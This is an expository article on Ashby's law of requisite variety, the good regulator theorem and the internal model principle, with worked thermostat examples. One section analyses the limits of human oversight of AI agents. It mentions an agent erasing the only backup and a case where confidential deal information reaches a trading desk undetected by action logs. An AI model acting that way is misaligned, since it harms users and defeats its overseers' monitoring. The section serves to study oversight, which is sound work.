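Counting treats a rare disturbance like a common one. *Entropy*, written H, is a measure of uncertainty that takes probabilities into account. Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits, but if one of them nearly always occurs, the entropy is close to zero. Ashby proved an entropy version of the law. In present-day notation, with E for the outcome and K for the passive protection in bits, it is

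H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D; R) − K.

I(D; R) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the response carries about the disturbance. The proof uses the fact that knowing the response cannot increase uncertainty about the outcome, so H(E) is at least H(E|R), the uncertainty that remains once the response is known. By the condition on the table, H(E|R) is at least H(D|R) − K, and H(D|R) equals H(D) − I(D; R). This version shows that responses help only if they match the disturbances. A regulator that chooses uniformly at random among a thousand responses has nearly 10 bits of variety, but its mutual information is zero, so it regulates nothing.

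Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had already proved a similar limit for messages. Under his tenth theorem, corrections sent over a separate channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information that channel can carry. Ashby matched the noise with the disturbance and the correction channel with the regulator. The message is then a constant, with an entropy of zero, because the regulator's task is to deliver the same outcome every time. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991), a posthumous reprint, Ashby recalls that he noticed the connection only after finding the law.

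### What the table leaves out

Ashby insisted that the law does not depend on experiment, since it only describes how outcomes can be arranged in a rectangular table. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called it "a limited tautology" and warned that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options. For example, a designer who only counts responses might add more of them where thicker walls would be enough. The empirical question in each case is whether the real situation fits the table.

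The table doesn't show the size of errors. Suppose the cooler took off only 1 degree. The regulator could again reduce eight outcomes to four by switching it on for every even amount of warming, but they would be 19, 21, 23 and 25. The variety is the same as before, but the room is too hot half the time. The table also leaves out the resources a response uses, so a cooler that needs a lot of electricity counts the same as one that needs little.

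Timing is missing too. In the game, R sees the disturbance and responds before the outcome occurs, but a thermostat gets no information about a cold flask until the water has begun to cool. Ashby showed that a regulator which receives only the error can't be perfect, because the better it holds the outcome constant, the less information it receives. In the one-move game, such a regulator achieves nothing. Real thermostats work because temperature changes gradually, so they can use the information from small errors to prevent large ones.

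Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), found a bound that doesn't need Ashby's condition. Let X be the state of the plant and C the action that the controller chooses. If ΔH is the amount of entropy that the action removes from the state, then

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The left side is the entropy that a controller with feedback can remove. ΔH_open is the most entropy that any action can remove without information about the state. Each bit of information the controller senses about the state therefore lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy.

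A controller can flip a switch or leave it alone, and the switch is equally likely to start up or down. If the controller doesn't know the starting position, it cannot make the final position any more certain. Knowing the starting position, which is one bit of information, lets it make sure the switch always finishes down. But a controller with a spring that pulls the switch down from either position needs no information to do this. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd call actions like the flip one-to-one and actions like the spring many-to-one. Ashby's condition on the columns rules out many-to-one responses.

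The open-loop term must be the best result over all starting distributions, not just the actual one. Suppose the state is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. One action sends 1 and 2 to 1 and leaves 3 and 4 unchanged, while a second sends 3 and 4 to 1 and moves 1 and 2 to 3 and 4. Either action removes half a bit if the controller knows nothing about the state. A controller that knows which pair the state is in has one bit of information, but it can remove two bits by always sending the state to 1. The bound still holds because the first action alone would remove a whole bit if the state were equally likely to start at 1 or 2 and never started at 3 or 4.

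Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that low entropy is not the same as good control. If a room stays at exactly 40 °C, its temperature has zero entropy, but the room is too hot. Their bound also covers only a single step. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex cost functions, which can penalize large errors more heavily than small ones.

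### Errors that grow by themselves

In an unstable plant, such as a stick balanced on a fingertip, an error grows unless something corrects it. The simplest case has one variable:

next *x* = *a* × *x* + *u*,

where *x* is the error, *u* is the regulator's push and *a* is greater than 1. Let *a* be 2, let *x* start between −1 and 1, and let the sensor send one bit per step, the sign of *x*. If *x* is positive, doubling takes it somewhere between 0 and 2, and a push of −1 brings it back between −1 and 1. A negative *x* gets the opposite push. One bit per step is enough to hold the error within those limits for ever.

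Now let *a* be 3. The same method can guarantee only that *x* lies between −1.5 and 1.5 after one step, and between −2.25 and 2.25 after two. A stronger motor would not help, because the regulator lacks the information to aim it. In general, *B* bits divide the interval of possible errors into 2ᴮ pieces, and the plant then stretches each piece by a factor of *a*. The interval stops growing only if 2ᴮ is at least *a*, which means

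*B* ≥ log₂ *a*.

For *a* = 3, this is about 1.58 bits per step. Touchette and Lloyd apply the same reasoning to a chaotic system whose small errors grow on average by a factor of 2^λ per step, and find that its controller needs at least λ bits per step.

The *data-rate theorem* covers linear plants with many variables. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the smallest sufficient capacity as the sum of the logarithms of the plant's unstable eigenvalues, which are the factors by which its errors grow. Errors that die away by themselves add nothing to the sum. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) points out that this capacity depends only on the product of the growth factors. A plant with two independent errors that each double therefore needs the same capacity as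 a plant with one error that quadruples.

The cooler needed fewer responses for a target range than for a setpoint. In the one-variable plant, a wider range does not lower the required rate, because an error of any size grows by the same factor. Outside disturbances change this. Suppose a random push of up to *d* in either direction arrives at every step, after the regulator has acted. The width *w* of the interval then settles where

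*w* = *a* × *w*/2ᴮ + 2*d*.

With *a* = 2 and *d* = 0.1, two bits per step hold the error within an interval 0.4 wide, and three bits narrow it to about 0.27. No rate can make the interval narrower than 0.2. One bit per step was enough without disturbances, but with them the interval grows without limit.

The regulator also needs information about the right part of the system. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves that the sensors must supply a minimum rate of information about the unstable part of the plant's state, so precise readings of anything else do not count toward that minimum.

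### AI agents and their overseers

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* presents the law as a theorem that a regulator R can completely control an environment E only if V(R) ≥ V(E), where V is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. It also requires that an AI agent's outputs and internal states each have at least as much variety as its environment. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) similarly requires the regulator to have the same number of states as the system.

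The theorem as stated is false because it leaves out Ashby's condition on the columns and does not mention a set of acceptable outcomes. In Ashby's five-row table, R has four responses (2 bits) against five disturbances (2.3 bits), and it can still get an *a* every time.

A correct version takes both omissions into account. If *g* outcomes are acceptable, and none of them appears more than *k* times in a column, then

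number of responses ≥ number of disturbances / (*k* × *g*).

The regulator needs as much variety as its environment when *k* and *g* are both 1. In that case it must hold a setpoint with no passive protection, and any two different disturbances would produce different outcomes if it responded to both in the same way. Much of the work software agents do requires less variety. For example, an agent that keeps a website running may face a thousand different faulty updates, and restoring the last working version may fix all of them.

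One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that has only text-editing tools, so it cannot manage a build system or work out which packages a program needs. The number of responses does not explain this weakness. A thousand more editing commands would not help, but a single package manager might be enough. The paper nearly makes this point when it says that a small set of tools that combine well can do more than a large, rigid set.

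In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the responses a system could make from those it will actually make, and require the second kind, its "effective variety", to match the variety of the environment. The distinction is sound, because a system that chose its responses by rolling dice could make many different ones without regulating anything. But they also describe a heater too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year, as short of variety. Adding settings would fix neither, since a weak heater can have as many settings as a strong one, and the thermostat's problem is that it takes readings too rarely.

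Human oversight raises the stakes. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue that the possible behaviours of AI agents multiply with the number of agents and tools while human capacity stays fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". With A for the agents' behaviour and O for the oversight, their condition is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O).

The right side is the mutual information between A and O, which cannot exceed H(O). The condition therefore holds for any overseer, even one who pays no attention, so it cannot show that oversight fails.

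A deployment can at least fail the second condition set by Telukunta and colleagues, which requires human variety, multiplied by the gain from automated triage and summaries, to be at least as great as the agents' variety. They want organizations to block any deployment that fails it. But they again assume that every behaviour needs its own response. If stopping an agent is always acceptable, two responses, "continue" and "stop", are enough for any number of behaviours. The overseer still has to know in time which to choose. Stopping an agent is no use after it has erased the only backup, and may itself be dangerous if the agent is flying an aircraft.

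Overseers can run short of information, and an exercise in Ashby's book shows how to check. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits per letter, for a total of 576,000 bits. That is less than 6 per cent of the enemy's 10 million, so he cannot achieve complete regulation if every difference between manoeuvres matters. If most of them call for the same reply, he may need far less information. Ashby was less careful about this when he suggested that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", although he left that claim for future testing.

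Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, uses the law of requisite variety to argue that a single audit cannot be the only check on agents that keep choosing new courses of action, and calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". Janssen adds that a legal limit can work as an essential variable only if someone can measure it and connect the measurement to a decision and an intervention. In Janssen's example, one agent is allowed to read confidential files about a deal, and another is allowed to message a trading desk. A breach occurs if information from the files reaches the desk. A log that records only which actions occurred, when, and whether they were permitted does not show where a message's content came from, so an overseer cannot use it to determine whether a breach occurred, however long the log is.

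## Must a good regulator contain a model of what it regulates?

The law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can achieve with a given amount of information, but it doesn't specify the regulator's internal structure. Fourteen years after Ashby published the law, he and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, set out to prove in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) that a good regulator must model the system it regulates. Designers had treated modelling as one of several possible methods. If the proof worked, a designer of airport traffic control could start by modelling the airport without fear of wasting time, and students of the brain would know that it must model its surroundings.

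People still cite this *good regulator theorem* for its title. Chin and colleagues, for example, conclude from it that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it acts on, and add that the model may have to include spatial, temporal and social structures. Claims like this usually concern an *internal model*, a part of a regulator whose behaviour reproduces that of something outside it. The 1970 proof does not show that a good regulator has such a part.

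### From a good outcome to a constant one

Conant and Ashby begin with five sets. D contains the disturbances, S the events in the system being regulated, R the regulator's actions, Z all possible outcomes, and G the good outcomes within Z. When a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant, D includes the bird's angle and the wind, S the movements of the bird and gun, and R the events in the hunter's brain. G contains the outcomes in which the shot hits. The hunter is a good regulator if R and S combine to give an outcome in G whatever the disturbance. So far this is Ashby's older idea of keeping the essential variables within their limits.

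Conant and Ashby then change the measure of success. They mention two alternatives, a small root-mean-square deviation and a small entropy H(Z), which is the uncertainty about the outcome. They choose entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl net. From then on, successful regulation means that H(Z) is as low as possible, and the proof does not use G.

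Conant and Ashby defend their choice of entropy on the grounds that it tends to agree with root-mean-square deviation, since both are zero when the outcome is constant. But the deviation is zero only if one measures it from the average outcome rather than from the setpoint. They add that a mathematician can devise examples in which the measures disagree. One example is the room that stays at exactly 40 °C, where the temperature has zero entropy but differs from the setpoint.

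### The proof

The proof takes two things as fixed. One is the probability p(*s*) of each state of the system, and the other is a rule ψ that gives the outcome *z* = ψ(*r*, *s*) when the regulator takes action *r* in state *s*. A regulator is then a list of probabilities p(*r*|*s*), one for each action in each state. Together these determine the probability of every outcome and therefore the entropy,

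H(Z) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*).

A regulator is *optimal* if no other list of probabilities gives a lower H(Z).

Suppose the weather is cold half the time, mild a quarter of the time and hot a quarter of the time. A heater raises a room's temperature by 8 °C. A cooler brings the room down to 20 °C but has no effect if the room is at 20 °C or below.

| Weather | Heater | Nothing | Cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
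| Cold | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Mild | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| Hot | 36 | 28 | 20 |

One regulator runs the heater in cold weather and the cooler in hot weather. In mild weather, it either runs the heater or does nothing, with equal probability. Overall, the room is at 20 with probability 7/8 and at 28 with probability 1/8, which gives an entropy of about 0.54 bits.

Conant and Ashby's lemma rules out this coin toss. It states that if an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, both actions must lead to the same outcome. Suppose they led to different outcomes, with overall probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, where *p*₁ is at least as large as *p*₂. The regulator could then take the action that leads to the commoner outcome slightly more often, which would move a small probability δ from *p*₂ to *p*₁. As δ grows, the entropy changes at the rate

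log₂ [(*p*₂ − δ) / (*p*₁ + δ)],

which is negative for every δ above zero. The entropy would fall, so the regulator was not optimal after all. In the example, giving up the heater in mild weather raises the probability of 20 to 1 and lowers the entropy to zero.

The lemma still allows randomness that makes no difference. In mild weather, doing nothing and running the cooler both leave the room at 20, so a regulator could toss a coin between them and remain optimal. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. They pick one of the equivalent actions in each state and set its probability to one. What remains is a mapping *h* that assigns a single action to each state:

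*r* = *h*(*s*).

The theorem is only that the actions of the simplest optimal regulator are a function of the system's state. The proof assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, to shorten the argument. Harwood (2025) gives a proof without this assumption in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

### How little the mapping requires

The proof is sound, and it shows that a regulator never needs to randomize to minimize entropy. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's events "seen through a mapping". After reviewing several definitions of a model and of *isomorphism*, an exact match of structure, they remark that one could make almost any assertion true, including their title, "simply by adjusting the definitions".

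The paper defines a model so broadly that nearly any regulator qualifies, including terrible ones. There are 27 ways to assign one of the three actions to each of the three kinds of weather, and only two are optimal. In mild weather, one of these does nothing and the other runs the cooler. But all 27 make the action a function of the weather, so they all count as models under this definition, even the one that runs the heater on hot days and the cooler on cold ones.

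The theorem also does not establish the isomorphism claimed in the paper's abstract. Nobody could tell mild weather from hot by watching the actions of the optimal regulator that runs the cooler in both. A mapping may even assign the same action to every state. Such a regulator carries no information about the system, yet it satisfies the theorem whenever that action minimizes the entropy.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, writes that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. One of his complaints is that Conant and Ashby switch problems without saying so. In their diagram, the disturbance reaches the system and the regulator separately, but in the proof the regulator chooses an action for each state, as if it could see the state directly. A device that only copies its input to its output would then count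 as a model of whatever it copies.

The theorem has more content with a small correction, in which the regulator sees some data X from which it could work out the state exactly. The simplest optimal regulator's action then depends on the data only through the state. For example, if falling pressure and a north wind are both signs of the same cold weather, it runs the heater in response to either. Wentworth thinks this is probably what Conant and Ashby intended.

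Even so, the corrected theorem describes which action the regulator takes in each state and, as Harwood stresses, leaves its internal structure open. Three wires from a weather-operated switch could produce the same mapping as a detailed simulation of the atmosphere. The theorem shows only that the regulator is equivalent in behaviour to one that first works out the state and then acts on it.

Others had trouble with the paper before and after Wentworth. The mathematician John Baez reported in 2016 that he had got stuck on its nonstandard notation and unclear hypotheses, and he offered a guess at its main idea. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) reports criticism of Conant and Ashby's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness". *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof covers only good regulators without unnecessary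 complexity, not "every" good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this limit in their comments on the theorem, so the fault lies more with their paper's title than with its mathematics.

Later writers rely on the title, though. Chin and colleagues conclude that a good decision must take account of its future effects. That is sensible advice, but the theorem covers only one state, one action and one outcome, so it doesn't address effects over time.

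### Constant at a deadly temperature

For a theory of goals, losing G matters more than any imprecision about models. Suppose the heater has a fourth setting, "full", which drives the room to 45 °C in any weather, where a safety switch holds it, and the cooler is slightly worse than before and can bring the room down only to 21 °C. A sensible regulator runs the heater normally in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and runs the cooler in hot weather. The room is then at 20 °C three-quarters of the time and at 21 °C the rest, so its temperature has an entropy of 0.81 bits. A regulator that always chooses "full" keeps the room at 45 °C, which gives an entropy of zero.

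The second regulator is the successful one by Conant and Ashby's definition, and the only optimal one, because no other regulator in this example reaches zero. It ignores the weather and may kill the people in the room. Under the theorem, it is also a model of the weather, because a constant action is a function of the state.

The same gap undermines the conclusion about the brain. Conant and Ashby describe the brain as a regulator for its owner's survival and infer that it must form models of its environment to be successful and efficient. But a dead animal's pulse is constant at zero, so its entropy is as low as possible. Ashby's limits on the essential variables separate the living animal from the dead one, but entropy does not, because it depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes and exchanging their labels would not change it.

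Entropy can also be high when regulation succeeds. If a room is at 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees equally often, its temperature is always within a target range of 19 to 22, yet the entropy is 2 bits. Because entropy doesn't depend on the limits, minimizing it penalizes harmless variation within them.

A reader of Harwood's article objected that entropy doesn't measure where the outcomes lie. Harwood replied that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, but not sufficient. A thermostat could average 25 °C by spreading the temperature evenly between −25 and 75 °C, but a better one would keep it close to 25 °C. The reply works for a setpoint, but a target range with more than one value doesn't require low entropy.

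Recording only whether the room is in or out of range does not fix the measure either, because a room that is always out of range has zero entropy. Adding randomness to the bad outcomes would help. If ten coin tosses were recorded whenever the room was out of range, permanent failure would score 10 bits and permanent success zero. But the 1970 proof requires the state and the action alone to determine the outcome, and the coin tosses would violate that condition. Someone would also first have to decide which outcomes are bad, which was the purpose of G.

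Later work can restore the limits. Virgo and colleagues use a "good set" of states, such as temperatures from 19 to 25 °C, while Wentworth replaces entropy with utility.

### Wentworth's repair

In Wentworth's version the regulator sees data X that may leave it uncertain about the state. For each value *x* it chooses the action *r* with the highest expected utility,

Σ P(*s*|*x*) × *u*(ψ(*r*, *s*)),

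where the sum runs over the possible states, and *u* is the score of an outcome. Under a range score with limits of 18 and 22, the regulator that always heats to 45 °C scores −23, and the sensible one scores zero. So the goal is back in the problem.

P(*s*|*x*) is the *posterior*, the probability of each state given the data. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the sum is the same for both, so an action that is optimal for one is optimal for the other. The simplest optimal regulator therefore chooses its action as a function of the posterior. It behaves as if it first worked out how likely each state is, then discarded the data and acted on those probabilities.

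Wentworth was unsure whether the same held for minimum entropy, because the choice that minimises entropy in one situation depends on the outcomes in others, whereas utility can be maximised in each situation separately. Suppose that on half of all days the room is stuck at 45 °C, and on the other half the regulator can choose between 20 and 45. When it has the choice, a regulator maximising utility would pick 20, while one minimising entropy would pick 45 so that every day is the same. Harwood proved that the entropy version also holds with partial information. A minimum-entropy regulator without needless randomness acts as a function of the posterior, even if the outcome depends partly on chance. Because the proof still measures regulation by entropy, it treats a room that is always at 45 °C as no worse regulated than one that is always at 20 °C.

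So far the regulator only behaves *as if* it had a model. To show that it must store one, Wentworth divides the information into two parts, X and Y. The regulator receives X, stores some information about it, called M, and loses access to X. Later it receives Y, which determines its task, and chooses its action using only M and Y.

Suppose a regulator controls the heater in a greenhouse. In the afternoon it receives weather data that put the probability of frost at *q*. In the evening it receives the price of heating for the night. Frost destroys plants worth 100 if the heater is off, so heating is the better choice whenever 100 × *q* is greater than the price. If the price is always 50, the regulator can decide in the afternoon, store a single bit ("heat" or "don't heat"), and discard the probability.

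Now suppose the price can be anything from 0 to 100. The regulator must then store *q* itself. If it stored the same thing for frost probabilities of 30 and 40 per cent, it would act the same way after both, whatever the price. But at a price of 35 it should heat in only one case. The same argument applies to any two different probabilities, since some price always lies between them. The regulator needs to store nothing else about the weather data, because two afternoons with the same *q* require the same action at every price.

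The general proof has the same two halves. If two values of X give different posteriors, some task requires different actions for them, so M must differ too. If they give the same posterior, the best action is the same in every task, so an M with no unnecessary information is the same for both. M therefore matches the posterior one to one, so it must contain the posterior probabilities, though it may encode them in any form, however hard to read.

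This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model than Conant and Ashby's mapping, and it needs correspondingly stronger assumptions. Wentworth lists four:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of expected utility.
- Information arrives at different times, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
- The regulator stores as little information as it can without losing optimality.
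- The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task has a different best action.

He also assumes there is only one optimal way to behave, mainly to keep the proof short. If its storage were unlimited, the greenhouse regulator could keep all the raw weather data and work out the probability in the evening. It would need to store only one bit if its task never varied.

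Real machines are seldom exactly optimal, and Wentworth's theorem does not cover regulators that are only nearly optimal. Suppose the greenhouse regulator rounds the probability of frost to the nearest 10 per cent. It will sometimes make the wrong choice, but only when the price is close to the break-even point, and the expected loss from each wrong choice is at most 5. If losses of this size are acceptable, the regulator can store one of eleven values instead of any value in a continuous range. It still has a rough model, so the conclusion holds approximately in this case, though not exactly.

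A reply to Wentworth, *some remarks on regulator theorems no one asked for*, considers the result almost trivial because it follows quickly from the fact that a posterior is the smallest summary of some data that loses nothing relevant. The reply also argues that an optimal regulator need only model what affects its utility, as in the greenhouse with a fixed price. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent can act well using a *value function*, which gives the total reward to expect from each state, without representing how the environment works. Wentworth's fourth condition excludes such cases by making every difference in the posterior matter to some task, so the reply mainly calls into question how often that condition holds, not the theorem itself.

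For setpoint-seeking systems, the answer depends on whether the limits are known in advance. An AI agent whose users give it new quantities to regulate and new target ranges with every task comes fairly close to meeting the condition of Wentworth's theorem, because it cannot know beforehand which facts will matter. If it also has to compress what it learns, there is some reason to expect it to store a broad model of its surroundings. A room thermostat has the same task every day and acts on the latest temperature, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to contain a model of the weather.

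## What did control theory prove about models inside regulators?

In 1976, B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham proved the *internal model principle*, a control theory theorem that is narrower and firmer than Conant and Ashby's theorem about models inside regulators. It applies to a regulator that cancels every disturbance of some class exactly, so that the error decays to zero, and still does so after small changes in the plant. Such a regulator must act on the measured error and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen credit E. J. Davison with the result as well.

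The original theorem covers linear plants whose laws stay the same over time and whose state is a finite list of numbers. The disturbances must also come from a linear system, the *exosystem*, which runs by itself, unaffected by the regulator. Such a system can produce a constant push or a sine wave, but not random noise. The whole loop must be stable, and a regulator of several quantities needs a copy of the exosystem's dynamics for each one.

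### A heated room with an unknown heat loss

Let *e* be the number of degrees by which a room falls short of its setpoint of 20 °C. The room loses heat at a constant rate of *d* degrees an hour, which nobody has measured. A heater at setting *u* warms it by *b* × *u* degrees an hour, so

d*e*/d*t* = *d* − *b* × *u*.

The simplest regulator makes the heating proportional to the error, *u* = *k* × *e*. The temperature stops changing when the heating equals the loss, *b* × *k* × *e* = *d*, which gives

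*e* = *d* / (*b* × *k*).

With a loss of 6 degrees an hour, *b* = 1 and *k* = 3, the room settles at 18 °C. The regulator can't close the remaining gap to the target temperature, because the heater runs only while there is an error. If the error vanished, the heater would shut off and the room would start to cool. Raising *k* to 30 cuts the offset to 0.2 degrees, but no value of *k* removes it. According to Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, engineers had understood by the 1930s that feedback alone makes the final error small only if the gain is high. A high gain is risky in practice, because real heaters and sensors respond late and a strong correction then overshoots.

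The remedy is to add up the past error and heat in proportion to the total as well:

*u* = *k* × *e* + *z*, where d*z*/d*t* = *c* × *e*.

While the room is too cold, *z* grows, and it stops growing only when *e* is zero. So if the room settles at all, it settles at exactly 20 °C, with *z* equal to *d*/*b*. This is *integral control*, the "I" in the PID controllers common in industry. The final error is zero for any loss and any heater strength, and in this simple room the loop is stable whenever *b*, *k* and *c* are positive. (With delays, too large a *c* causes hunting.)

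The sum *z* is the internal model. A constant loss obeys the equation d*d*/d*t* = 0, and once the error is zero, the integrator obeys an equation of the same form, d*z*/d*t* = 0. A regulator of this kind needs the model because it receives no input at zero error, yet the heater must keep replacing the heat the room loses. Some part of the regulator therefore has to hold a constant output, of any size, without input. The equation doesn't specify the size of the loss, so the regulator has only the constancy of the loss built in and gets the amount from the error.

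An integrator is the wrong model for a loss that varies. Suppose the loss rises and falls by 3 degrees an hour over each day and night. With *k* = 3 and *c* = 2, the error keeps swinging by about 0.4 degrees either way, because the integrator is always catching up. To cancel the cycle, the regulator needs an oscillator with the same period:

d*w*/d*t* = *ωv* + *g* × *e* and d*v*/d*t* = −*ωw*, with *ω* = 2π/24 per hour,

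where *w* is added to the heater setting and *g* is another positive gain. At zero error, *w* traces a 24-hour sine wave for ever. If any daily swing remained in the error, it would push the oscillator in time with its own motion, as a parent pushes a child on a swing, and *w* would keep growing. The system can therefore settle only when the daily swing in the error has gone. An oscillator with a period of 23 hours would leave some of it.

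### How much depends on "exactly"

Suppose the integrator leaks, losing 1 per cent of its total each hour. The room then settles where *e* = *d* / (*b* × (*k* + 100*c*)), which is 0.03 degrees with the same numbers as before. The regulation is no longer exact because the copy isn't, but the error is too small for anyone in the room to notice.

The principle applies to setpoints that a regulator must hold exactly. If any temperature from 19 to 21 °C will do, a purely proportional regulator with *k* = 6 can keep the temperature in that range under any constant loss of up to 6 degrees an hour, and it contains no model. For a narrower range, this regulator needs either a higher gain or a better copy of the disturbance, and a designer may choose the gain.

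The theorem also assumes a linear plant. Ruffini notes that engineers can build regulators with internal models for nonlinear plants that meet some further conditions, but that there is no complete nonlinear counterpart of the linear theorem, which proves that the model is necessary.

### Sensing the cause or sensing the error

The heated room contradicts a part of the 1970 paper that is less well known than its title. Conant and Ashby distinguished two kinds of regulation. An *error-controlled* regulator responds to a deviation after it occurs, while a *cause-controlled* one senses the disturbance itself and acts before there is any deviation. A cow uses both to regulate its temperature. A centre in its brain increases heat production when the blood cools, but when an experimenter drives ice-cold air past the animal, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the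 skin have already sensed the cold. Conant and Ashby called error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method", arguing that it must always leave some variation in the outcome.

The table gives the final error, in degrees, for three regulators of the room, all with *k* = 3. The second also measures the heat loss and adds that amount to the heater setting, so it is cause-controlled. The third has an integrator and measures only the error.

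| Conditions | Proportional only | With measured heat loss | With integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 6, heater at full strength | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of 9, heater at full strength | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of 6, heater at half strength | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The cause-controlled regulator fails in the last row, even though it measures the loss perfectly, because it relies on an outdated figure for the heater's strength. The integrator keeps increasing the heat until the room is warm. Wonham states the general result that perfect regulation that survives changes in the system's parameters requires both an internal model and error feedback, the method Conant and Ashby called primitive.

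They were right about the start, though, because the room has to cool before the integrator can respond. In the first two rows *z* must climb from zero to *d*, rising by *c* for every degree-hour of error, so with *c* = 2 a loss of 6 causes 3 degree-hours of discomfort. A regulator that measured the loss would avoid this. They were also right about disturbances with no pattern, such as gusts that change unpredictably from moment to moment, since the error always reveals the change too late. But a constant or cyclic disturbance can be predicted from its past, so the early errors contain all the information the regulator needs, and the integrator or oscillator stores it.

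The internal model principle also corrects Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, in which the regulator is supposed to model the system it regulates. The integrator models the disturbance instead, and the same integrator would work in an oven or a water tank. To choose gains that keep the loop stable, a designer must still know that the heater warms the room rather than cooling it, and roughly how fast. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen show that a robust controller splits into one part that contains the copy of the exosystem and another that stabilizes the loop.

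### A filter that ignores its observations

Wonham's 2018 note restates the principle for plain sets and functions, replacing linearity with other assumptions. The main one is that the controller responds only to error, and therefore runs by itself whenever the error is zero. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation written during a fellowship at the agent theory group Dovetail, calls "feedback" an odd name for this condition, since it describes a controller that ignores its surroundings while the error is zero.

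Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, went through these assumptions one at a time. They also asked whether the resulting "model" has anything to do with the models of cognitive science, where a brain is often said to hold beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule. By their definition, an isolated system M models another, X, if there is a map *μ* from the states of X onto the states of M that keeps step with both:

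*μ*(next *x*) = next *μ*(*x*).

For example, a controller might switch between settings A and B each time the day passes from morning to afternoon, evening, night and back to morning. Morning and evening map to A, and afternoon and night map to B. Whenever the day moves to its next part, the controller moves to the setting mapped to that part. The controller is therefore a model of the day, although a coarse one because it has the same setting for morning and evening.

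Baltieri and colleagues prove that a controller is a model in this sense if it always brings the system into the target states and keeps it there, and runs by itself once the system is there. It models the whole settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. It models the environment alone only if each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, an assumption they find hard to justify in general. The assumption holds in the heated room, where each heat loss occurs with one resting temperature and one value of the integrator, so the correction to Conant and Ashby still holds in the linear case.

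The Bayesian interpretation comes from reading the map in reverse. When the controller is at A, one can treat it as believing that it is morning or evening. When it moves to B, the belief becomes "afternoon or night", which is what a person reasoning from the first belief would conclude. This is a simple form of *Bayesian filtering*, which tracks a hidden state as it changes over time, but with sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. However, nothing the controller observes alters its beliefs. A person who saw the sun rise could rule out evening, while this controller would keep alternating between the same two beliefs.

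For an AI with a few setpoints, the theorem therefore describes only modest knowledge, like a clock that runs in time with the disturbance, and it may not apply at all. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a controller working against noise, with a margin of error around its setpoint, has to keep reacting even inside the margin. The theorem doesn't apply to such a controller because it never runs by itself. The same is true of most practical systems with target ranges, and of a general agent that keeps observing the world while things are going well.

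### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues, who also wrote the Bayesian paper, drop the assumption that the controller runs by itself. In their model, an agent's internal state determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. The goal is a "good set" of joint states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if this set contains a non-empty region that the joint system never leaves once inside.

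Their thermostat, which has to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C, could follow simple rules. It has two states, on and off. At each step, the room warms by a degree if the heater is on and cools by a degree if it is off. The sensor reports "low" at 20 or below, "high" at 24 or above, and "middle" otherwise. The thermostat switches on at "low" and off at "high". If it starts on at 20, it can be on only at temperatures from 20 to 23, and off only from 21 to 24. These pairs of state and temperature make up a region that the system never leaves.

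An observer can now read the thermostat's state as a belief about the room's temperature. "On" means that the room is between 20 and 23, and "off" that it is between 21 and 24. If the thermostat is on, one more step of heating must bring the room to between 21 and 24. If the sensor then reports "high", the room must be at 24, and the thermostat switches off. The new belief, "between 21 and 24", is vaguer than the evidence allows, but it is true. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose information like this. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently in this way and always imply that the goal is being met.

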